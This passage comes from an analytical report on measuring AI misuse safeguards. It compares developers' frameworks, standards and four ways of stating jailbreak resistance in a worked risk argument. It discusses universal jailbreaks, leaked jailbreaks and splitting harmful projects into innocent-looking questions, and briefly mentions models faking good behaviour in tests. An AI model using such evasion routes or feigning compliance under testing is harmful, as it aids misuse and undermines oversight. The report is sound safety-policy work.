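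xAI repeated the limit word for word in its framework of 30 December 2025, but it no longer stands. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 contains no numerical limit on answers. xAI now considers the scale and probability of the remaining harm, reviews risk tiers, adds safety margins and reaches "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In principle this is an improvement, because the remaining harm is what a risk argument is about. But xAI has replaced a weak promise that somebody could check with a better-aimed one that nobody outside the company can.

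xAI's published results don't show whether it kept the old limit. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model answered 7% of harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. These requests came from a general set of requests that violate xAI's policy, not from the restricted biology and chemistry benchmark, so the 7% doesn't show a breach of the limit. With jailbreaks added, the model answered 2% or fewer. As with the three MLCommons systems that did better under attack, the model may have recognised the jailbreaks. If so, the lower figure is weak evidence of how it would respond to unfamiliar ones.

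xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. The jailbreaks used to test the underlying model were single-turn templates. For the later Grok 4.6, xAI cites an outside test of disguised and hazardous biology tasks. Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% both for refusing those tasks and for completing routine work. In *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, LatchBio, which ran the test, attributes the refusals mainly to the model's intelligence and not to input classifiers. A refusal rate just above 50% would be far below the old limit, but the tasks in this test were disguised and the restricted queries may not have been.

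### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, but most of its structure dates from version 3.0, which took effect in February. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of capability to the mitigations needed to keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

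For models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic itself promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", together with access controls, red-teaming and bounties. Its summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention no change to this promise (Anthropic, 2026).

The promise sets a minimum but doesn't specify how to measure "robust". Early versions of the classifiers blocked over 95% of attempts in an automated test, and one yielded an accepted universal jailbreak after about 3,700 hours of public attack. A successor could block 97% of attempts but fall to a universal jailbreak in half the time, and Anthropic could argue either way about whether it had kept the promise. The minimum also stays fixed as models improve. If a jailbreak takes as long to find as it did in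 2025 but unlocks a more capable model, residual uplift has risen.

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is closer to a safety case. A developer should make a strong argument about uplift, namely that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its models. Anthropic expects this to require a strong case about evasion effort and persistence, showing that jailbreakers can't get round the safeguards reliably and for long. Clymer and colleagues order their argument the same way. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

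For weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did, the stricter recommendation is that even well-resourced teams should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. For this threat, Anthropic itself plans only to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so it's doubtful that any developer could meet the stricter standard today.

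Anthropic also has a goal for its internal red team, which it wants to be better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its bounty programmes combined before its models can dramatically accelerate research. Counting the jailbreaks each side finds would show whether Anthropic had met this goal, but not how long an attacker would need to find one.

Under the same policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the absolute risk left after mitigations, separately for each kind of threat. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules handle the baseline sensibly, because a developer can't use a rival's weak safeguards to leave its own risk out of the report. Anthropic describes the reports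 as quantifying risk, but version 3.0 of the policy sets no unit or threshold.

Anthropic mostly reports results as hours of testing and universal jailbreaks found. In an account of its safeguards, it says the most worrying jailbreaks are "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. For Fable 5, it reported that thousands of hours of testing before launch found none. It has not committed to a minimum number of hours, so a future model in which testers found such a jailbreak after ten hours would not breach a stated limit.

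### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires a model with high capability in a dangerous field to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, which may include red-teaming that relates success to the resources spent, jailbreaks seen in earlier deployments, and results from bounties. Such red-teaming comes close to producing an evasion cost curve, but the framework sets no threshold that the curve must meet.

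OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on risk acceptance, risk tiers and safety mitigations, under much the same headings as xAI's 2026 framework. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are more specific, and include the result that outside experts needed six hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak. OpenAI went ahead with the release after changing the safeguards, but the cards don't include a commitment to withhold a model if a jailbreak takes less than a given time.

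Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Google DeepMind can make a model that reaches a critical capability level generally available only after an internal governance body has judged its safety case adequate. The company also acknowledged in 2025 that red-teaming measures how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, and that linking this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

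Other researchers have since supplied parts of that link. The uplift model by Clymer and colleagues converts evasion effort into expected harm. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and the jailbreak tests by Zhu and colleagues provide evidence for some of the steps. No one has yet published a calculation of expected harm from a real red team's results on a released model.

The numbers that do appear in promises and laws mostly describe how large a single disaster would have to be before it counts:

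| Source of the definition | People harmed | Or damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI's framework of August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
| California's frontier AI law, which xAI adopted in December 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion |

None of these is the threshold T, because T limits expected harm, which also depends on probability. A developer that tolerated one disaster with 100 deaths every 50 years would be accepting two expected deaths a year. Tolerating one such disaster every year would also be consistent with xAI's definition.

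### The European code and the American guidance

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the models with the most serious risks. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, define measurable risk tiers, and decide with a safety margin whether the risk is acceptable. Their safeguards must be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.

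Developers who follow the code should also consider how well their mitigations work as planned, how far somebody could circumvent them, and whether they are likely to weaken. These are the right topics, and they correspond roughly to block rate, evasion effort and persistence. But the developer and its regulator decide what "sufficiently" means. A developer's tiers must refer to what the model can do and may also use estimates of risk, so a developer can comply by setting precise capability tiers and describing its safeguards in words.

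xAI's latest revision of its framework illustrates the result. The xAI framework of June 2026 follows the code's chapter closely, with its risk scenarios, tiers and acceptance decisions, but no longer contains the limit. The code didn't require xAI to drop the number. It evidently didn't make xAI keep it either.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. It advises developers to decide in advance how much misuse risk they will accept, to have red teams try to bypass the safeguards, and to match the strength of the safeguards to the risk. The guidance is voluntary and sets no threshold for block rate, time to a universal jailbreak or residual uplift.

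### GovAI's proposals

Developers could publish comparable figures long before anyone agrees on a limit, and GovAI makes seven recommendations for doing so, all on biological misuse. It recommends that developers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results by category of biological risk, along with the false-positive rate on harmless prompts. It also recommends that they report in a standard form how easily someone can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs after a bypass.

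A developer could report together that a model blocked 99% of a shared test set, that an expert took five hours to jailbreak it, and that it lost 8% of its accuracy under the jailbreak. Developers now publish these measurements separately or not at all. A threat specialist could do much more with all three than with any one of them.

GovAI wants a separate report for each major deployment, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an extreme case of this. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 covered only the desktop version of Codex. Attackers will choose the weakest deployment they can reach. If a jailbreak takes 200 hours to find in the chat application and three through the API, the average of about 100 hours describes neither deployment.

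Under two further recommendations, developers would specify how their safeguard requirements tighten as biological uplift grows, even within one capability tier, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings. This would correct the weakness in a fixed floor such as Anthropic's. The remaining recommendations would protect legitimate research by having developers give vetted scientists broader access, with more oversight to compensate for the looser restrictions.

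GovAI also sketches how to combine results for the whole stack of safeguards into composite "safeguard levels", each meant to be adequate against certain kinds of attacker. Attackers have to get past every layer of a given deployment, so strong identity checks can make up for a weaker classifier. But they can choose which deployment to attack, so a well-protected application can't make up for a poorly protected API. Like the ranks on the severity scale for jailbreaks, these levels would have to be translated into hours or harm before anyone could use them in a calculation.

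### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

The FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which Timm and colleagues published with their leaderboard, goes further and sets a pass/fail threshold. To pass, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or readily discoverable jailbreak from a set of common techniques can reliably get the model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. In their tests, "reliably" means on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

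Timm and colleagues state that meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure, because the standard leaves out some jailbreak methods, some kinds of harm and every failure other than misuse. A model that fails it has safeguards behind the state of the art, since other developers already use publicly described defences that stop the attacks it covers. They argue that setting the level a model ought to reach would take detailed risk modelling, whereas a minimum only has to match what competitors have shown to be possible.

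By this standard, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail. Testers found no failure in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, nor in their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. That result is slightly weaker than a pass because the testers tried only a tiny sample of possible combinations. They also used ordinary chat requests and didn't test models working as agents, an omission that matters for cyber misuse.

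The floor depends on how good the best developers' defences are, not on how much harm a jailbreak would cause. If models became twice as dangerous and defences didn't change, every model that passes today would still pass. A regulator could reasonably use the standard to order repairs, but a pass can't show that the remaining risk is below T.

### Three older ways of stating protection

Engineers in other fields settled on units for protection long ago, and each unit contains an assumption about who or what will test it.

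Functional safety deals with equipment such as the valve that shuts off a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 rates rarely used equipment of this kind by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. The third of its four levels requires a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The calculation of risk is then simple:

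accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If the pressure in a reactor gets too high once a year and the valve fails one time in a hundred, there will be one accident a century on average. A safeguard with a 99% block rate also fails one time in a hundred, but the standard used for the valve assumes no adversary. An attacker who is blocked can try a different method, and can return a hundred times in an afternoon. When engineers have to account for attackers, they use another standard, IEC 62443, which defines its security levels by the attacker's skill, resources and motivation.

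Under the American standard UL 687, a safe rated TL-30 has a door that withstands 30 minutes of attack with a specified range of hand and power tools. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe, and they may study its construction beforehand. The standard thus assumes an expert with good information but limited tools, and the owner also assumes that a guard or the police will interrupt the attack in time. The number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak is the same type of measure. The AI Security Institute's testers attack the safeguard as the UL testers attack the safe, and the developer's monitoring and bans are meant to interrupt a real attacker as the police would.

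The analogy fails after the first success. A burglar who has drilled through one safe must spend about as long drilling through the next, even with perfect instructions. In the terms used earlier for search and answers, most of his effort is in c, the effort for each use, whereas a universal jailbreak takes a lot of effort to find and almost none to reuse. If somebody posted a phrase online that opened every TL-30 safe, the 30-minute rating would no longer indicate how long it takes to open one.

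Cryptographers state a cipher's strength as the amount of computation needed to break it. A cipher has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2^128 operations. An attacker trying a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the whole design, is as clever as anyone alive, and can often submit messages of his own choosing and study the results, but doesn't have the key or unlimited computing power.

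The figure is not a proof because it rests on the best known attack, but decades of public attempts have not found a better one. Each extra bit also doubles the work of trying every key while adding almost no work for the defender. No known classifier setting increases the work of finding a jailbreak in this way. FAR.AI's dollar prices resemble computational work in form, but they assume an attacker who uses a fixed list of techniques, and an inventive attacker may find a method that costs a small fraction of the price.

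Of the three, safes offer the closest model for how to use such a figure. The testing laboratory certifies how many minutes a safe resists attack, without estimating how many burglars there are. An insurer takes that rating as given and decides how much cash it will cover in a safe of that grade, which is in effect a downstream risk argument. Insurers can do this because they have long records of burglary claims. No such records exist for catastrophic misuse of AI, so anyone who converts hours of jailbreak resistance into harm has to rely on estimates instead.

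## Each quantity tested in the same risk argument

Suppose a fictional developer plans to offer an assistant for one calendar year. It claims that the assistant will add less than 100 units of expected harm in that year through novices who attempt one kind of attack. The attackers are those of the worked example above, who make ten attempts a year and would gain an uplift of 262.5 units from the assistant without safeguards. The developer could describe its safeguards in four ways:

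- **Block rate.** The safeguards stop at least 99% of a stated set of harmful requests.
- **Bounty.** Participants in a bounty searched for 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak.
- **Residual uplift.** With the safeguards in place, the assistant adds less than 100 units of expected harm a year.
- **Evasion effort.** A novice with less than $30,000 needs at least E(r) hours to get r harmful requests answered, until 31 December or until somebody reports a leaked jailbreak, whichever comes first. Here E(r) is 4r, or four hours per request.

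Whichever quantity the developer chooses, it must add three premises that Clymer and colleagues also include in their safety case. Threat specialists and capability testers must show that no other kind of attack could push the harm over the threshold. Safety researchers must show that the model behaves with customers as it did in the tests. Clymer and colleagues argue that models don't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing, but this argument weakens as models improve. Finally, security staff must keep the safeguards in place by preventing anyone from stealing the model and running it without them. The AI Security Institute's guide to safeguard evaluation doesn't cover theft.

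Under the strict rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an open doubt about one claim leaves that claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the argument's conclusion, unsupported until someone refutes the doubt or accepts it as residual.

### Block rate

To get from 99% to the claim about harm, the developer needs the threat specialists' estimates of attempts, persistence, damage and the help that the unguarded model would give. It also needs these premises:

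1. The test set resembles what novices would ask, including their disguises (threat specialists and red-teamers).
2. The judge misses few harmful answers (evaluators).
3. Success with one request doesn't make the next one easier (red-teamers, after a separate search for universal jailbreaks).
4. Each try costs the attacker a known amount of time or money (the team that runs accounts and bans).
5. The rate lasts all year (the safeguard team, by retesting).

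The premise about the test set is hard to satisfy. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that a search of standard collections of jailbreak requests found no questions that guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. A developer could therefore block 99% of such a collection and still withhold only answers that a weaker model would supply. Maple and colleagues add that a developer may train a system to recognise features of known jailbreaks and reject any prompt that contains them, even a harmless one. This raises the block rate on known jailbreaks but may do little against new ones.

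The weakest premise is that one success doesn't make the next easier. Suppose each try takes 2.4 minutes. The failures of safeguard A above are independent, so each answer takes four hours on average. The uplift is then 82.5 units, and the claim holds. A few strategies always work against safeguard B, so only the first answer takes four hours on average. The uplift is then about 256 units, almost as much as with no safeguards.

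The best argument for the block rate is that outsiders with the test set can repeat the measurement without having to estimate the number of terrorists. But the block rate doesn't supply all the premises the risk argument needs. To supply the rest, a developer has to find out how long an attacker needs to get each answer, which means measuring evasion effort.

### Bounty

The bounty result needs the same estimates from threat specialists, and these premises:

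1. Participants were at least as skilled and determined as novices, and reported what they found (the bounty's organiser).
2. The chance of success per hour follows a known pattern as a person keeps searching (the organiser, if it recorded individual search times).
3. Combining several narrow jailbreaks takes at least as much effort as finding a universal one (red-teamers).
4. Novices can't get a jailbreak from somebody else (staff who watch forums and black markets).
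5. The system on sale resists attack at least as well as the one in the bounty (the safeguard team).

Whether the claim holds can depend on the pattern of searching alone. The two bounds calculated above are both for 3,000 hours shared by 183 people. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the uplift is about 92 units, which is below the threshold. If people learn as they search, it is about 206, more than twice the threshold.

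Physicists faced a similar problem when they argued from astronomical evidence that particle colliders wouldn't destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* stresses that such arguments bound a risk rather than estimate it, and that very small bounds require great confidence in the theoretical assumptions. The true risk could be zero, just as there may be no universal jailbreak for the bounty to find, but the developer can't count on that.

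The premise that novices can't get a jailbreak from others is weaker still, because the bounty provides no evidence for it. Staff who watch forums can report that no jailbreak has leaked so far, but they can't rule out a later leak.

Participants in a bounty adapt, as attackers do, and try things that no test designer thought of. If many skilled people search seriously and fail, there is probably no easy universal jailbreak. But the number of hours searched doesn't show how good the search was. A developer could recruit unskilled participants, pay them badly and still truthfully report 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak being found. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say it is naive to argue that outsiders can't misuse a model because its developer tried to and failed, since a bad actor may put in much more effort.

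### Residual uplift

To get from the statement about residual uplift to the claim, the developer only has to add the premises that all four statements share and confirm that the statement and the claim use the same baseline and cover the same year.

That is also the main objection to it. The developer set out to prove that the added harm is below 100 units, and offers as its premise that the added harm is below 100 units. All the difficult premises are still needed, but now they lie underneath the statement, where a reader can't see them:

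1. How many people attempt an attack, how long they persist and how much damage a success does (threat specialists).
2. How often they would succeed without the assistant, and with it unguarded (threat specialists and capability testers).
3. How much the safeguards slow them down (red-teamers).

The estimates of attempts and damage are the weakest, because nobody has a record of such attacks to check them against.

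A supporter of residual uplift could answer that a conclusion may also serve as a premise if it has evidence of its own, such as a large trial that measured uplift directly. But the trial by Hong and colleagues left an interval far too wide for this purpose, and trials can't safely give novices dangerous tasks. For now the developer has to calculate residual uplift, and because the calculation requires a figure for the safeguards as an input, residual uplift can't be that figure.

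The safeguard team can't vouch for the statement either. Engineers who build large systems from separate parts use contracts to divide responsibility. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), whoever argues for a component must show that it meets its guarantee if certain assumptions about everything outside it hold. To guarantee residual uplift, a safeguard team would have to guarantee the behaviour of terrorists and rival companies, which is outside its component.

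The case for residual uplift is still strong, because it describes what the public cares about. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) presents an assurance argument as a link between "something measurable" and a guarantee useful to the people affected. Unlike block rates and bounty hours, residual uplift can't look excellent when the expected harm is large. Stating it also requires the developer to say what attackers could do without its model. These are good reasons for the developer as a whole to state residual uplift, with the threat specialists responsible for their part of it.

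### Evasion effort

At four hours per request, the worked example gives an uplift of 82.5 units, which is below the threshold. Besides the threat specialists' estimates, this needs:

1. The requests in the test cover what a novice would need (threat specialists).
2. Novices need at least as long as the tests indicate (the red team's organisers).
3. Each further request still takes four hours beyond the range of the test (red-teamers, through longer tests).
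4. The developer learns of leaks quickly and repairs them quickly (the staff who monitor and update the system).

The evasion-effort statement is close to a form that safety engineers already use. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022), a paper about a factory, writes each contract as a condition, a component, a property the component will provide, and a level of confidence. The evasion-effort statement gives the attacker's resources and the expiry terms as conditions, and four hours per request as the property, but it has no level of confidence. The developer should add one, because promising at least four hours with 95% confidence is different from promising it on best judgement.

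The expiry terms leave a gap because the statement ends when somebody reports a leak, but the claim about harm covers the whole year. In the worked example, each day of work adds a fixed amount to an attacker's chance of success, so the effect of a leak is easy to calculate. If every attacker has free access to a leaked jailbreak for one month, the uplift for the year rises from 82.5 to 97.5 units, just under the threshold. Two such months raise it to 112.5, which is over the threshold. Both totals would be higher if attackers also used the leak to collect answers for later.

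The premise most open to doubt is that novices need at least as long as the tests indicate. Red-teamers work for pay and stop when their contract ends. A real misuser may be driven by a grievance, keep trying for years, and get help from friends who know more. The margin for error is also small. The uplift exceeds 100 units if novices need less than about 3.2 hours per request, which would be the case if the developer had overestimated their time by a third.

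The developer can answer part of this objection by making the red team's job easier than a novice's. Shah and colleagues suggest giving red-teamers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the thresholds at which the safeguards act. They also want red-teamers to work separately from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't overlook the same weakness. Clymer and colleagues mention going further and telling red-teamers the correct answer in advance, so that they can see at once where the model has gone wrong. The developer then has to stop them from pasting the answer into the prompt and asking the model to repeat it.

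These advantages make it likely that an average novice takes longer than an average red-teamer, but not that every novice does. The developer could check this by giving the same test to some people with a novice's background. That would weaken the objection but not remove it, because these people would still lack a real attacker's motives.

### The four statements against the five tests

The table assumes that each statement stands as written, without the missing premises.

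| Test | Block rate | Bounty | Residual uplift | Evasion effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the calculation of harm | No, because the time per answer is unknown | No, because total hours don't give one person's time | Yes, as its result | Yes, as an input |
| Holds against an attacker who adapts | No | Partly, since participants adapt but don't have to share finds | Yes, because it counts whatever attackers achieve | Yes, if red-teamers may use any method |
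| Evidence can bound it | Yes, for the stated set | Yes, given a pattern of searching | Only very loosely | Partly, if novices are no faster than red-teamers |
| The safeguard team can vouch for it | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly, with threat specialists choosing the requests |
| States how long it holds | No | No | No | Yes |

A developer could easily add an expiry date to the other three statements, but it would then need a reason to believe that each figure will hold until that date. For a block rate the reason might be a daily retest, but for residual uplift the developer would have to forecast its rivals' releases.

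### Four changes in the world

A good statement should also help the developer notice when its argument no longer holds. The next table shows how four changes affect each statement.

| Change | Block rate | Bounty | Residual uplift | Evasion effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable model behind the same safeguards | True, but less informative | True of the old system, but useless | False if the model helps attackers enough | True and usable, if jailbroken answers don't get easier to obtain |
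| A published universal jailbreak | True but useless | True but useless | False unless the repair is quick | Expires |
| A rival model with equal abilities and no safeguards | True but useless | True but useless | True or false, depending on the baseline | True, but no longer protects anyone |
| A misuser who asks only innocent-looking questions | True but useless | True but useless | False if the estimate left out this route | False if red-teamers missed this route |

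Suppose a new, more capable model doubles what each day of unguarded help adds to an attacker's chance of success. If evading the safeguards still takes four hours per request, the uplift rises from 82.5 to 202.5 units. The 99% block rate may not change. The residual-uplift statement becomes false, but the developer will notice only if it repeats the calculation. With the evasion-effort statement, capability testers can update their own estimate without changing the safeguard team's figure.

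The four hours may not hold for a more capable model. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less accuracy under a jailbreak. A clumsy technique that spoiled the old model's answers might get good ones from the new model, so red-teamers would get requests answered sooner. The developer should repeat at least part of the red-team test before reusing the four-hour figure.

**A published jailbreak.** The block-rate statement stays the same unless somebody adds the new technique to the test set. The statement that the bounty ended without a find also remains true. A developer could therefore keep both statements on its website while people copied the jailbreak from a forum. Residual uplift for the year stays below 100 units only if the developer repairs the safeguards within about five weeks. The evasion-effort statement expires as soon as somebody reports the leak, so everyone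 who relied on it knows they need a new one. If the jailbreak circulates privately, the statement remains in force even though it is false.

An attacker refused by one model can try another, and Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around" in this way. In the worked example, all ten attackers would use a rival model without safeguards, and expected harm would rise to 300 units. Residual uplift is zero if the baseline is a world with the rival but without the developer's assistant, so the statement is true in the case where the public is in most danger. If the baseline is a world without AI, the added harm is 262.5 units and the statement is false.

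The evasion-effort statement stays true, and an analyst can correctly conclude from it that attackers have no reason to bother with the guarded model. But the four hours no longer prevent anything. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that a rival's release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI also speaks of keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but if the rival has none, almost any safeguard would meet that condition.

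**Innocent-looking questions.** Neither a block rate nor a search for universal jailbreaks detects a project split into ordinary questions. Whether a statement of evasion effort accounts for one depends on the red team. Clymer and colleagues say their red-teamers could submit any question, which "somewhat" covers harmless requests that yield the same information. The statement is still true if the red team tried splitting and needed four hours per answer. If it missed a way of splitting that takes one hour, the statement is false and the uplift is about 181 units.

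### The cost of stacking cautious assumptions

Because so many premises are uncertain, the developer will want to make a cautious assumption for each. Regulators of health risks have long done the same. Nichols and Zeckhauser write in *The Perils of Prudence* that if one set of assumptions implies a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and another implies 1 in 10,000, most agencies would use the second even if it were much less likely to be accurate.

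A single cautious assumption distorts the risk estimate only a little, but the effects of several multiply. In the example, suppose the developer doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the unguarded model's help, and assumes evasion takes half as long. Each change looks modest, but together they raise the uplift from 82.5 units to about 1,220. Bringing it back under 100 would require a red-teaming time of about 46 hours per request, compared with 3.2 hours under the central estimates.

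To reach that level, the developer would probably have to tighten its classifiers a great deal, and many of the additional refusals would fall on chemists and security researchers. It might instead withhold the assistant altogether. Either choice could be right, but the developer should know that it has asked for about fifteen times as much protection as its central estimates require. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* makes the same criticism of the American programme for cleaning up polluted sites, arguing that the Environmental Protection Agency first decided what risk was acceptable and then issued guidelines for calculating risk that led to far more protection than that decision required.

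Some members of a National Academies committee proposed an alternative that still allows for caution. They wanted the agency to judge its default assumptions equally by their scientific plausibility and their tendency to protect public health. Under that rule, the developer could assume that novices are as quick as paid experts if it has some evidence for this, but not that every novice is a genius.

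A developer could also apply its caution to the final result rather than to each input. Suppose four inputs multiply together, their errors are independent, and each has a 10% chance of being more than double its central estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 10% chance of being more than four times its central estimate. Doubling all four inputs multiplies that estimate by 16. The true product would exceed this higher figure only about once in 190 cases, so a developer that wanted 90% confidence would end up with more than 99%.

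Which assumption is cautious also depends on the question being asked. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) gives an example from structural engineering. Under a constant force, flexible supports increase the stress in a structure, so a cautious engineer assumes flexible supports. If the structure has to move by a fixed distance, stiffer parts produce larger internal forces, so a cautious engineer assumes stiff ones. The same applies to the baseline in a misuse argument, where a high estimate of what novices can do without AI is cautious for a public health agency but not for the developer.

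The factor of four also depends on the errors being independent. If there are more attackers than expected, they may also share jailbreaks more readily and get more out of the model, because they have more people to learn from. If the errors in all four inputs were perfectly correlated, the product would have a 10% chance of exceeding 16 times its central value, and the developer that doubled every input would have been right.
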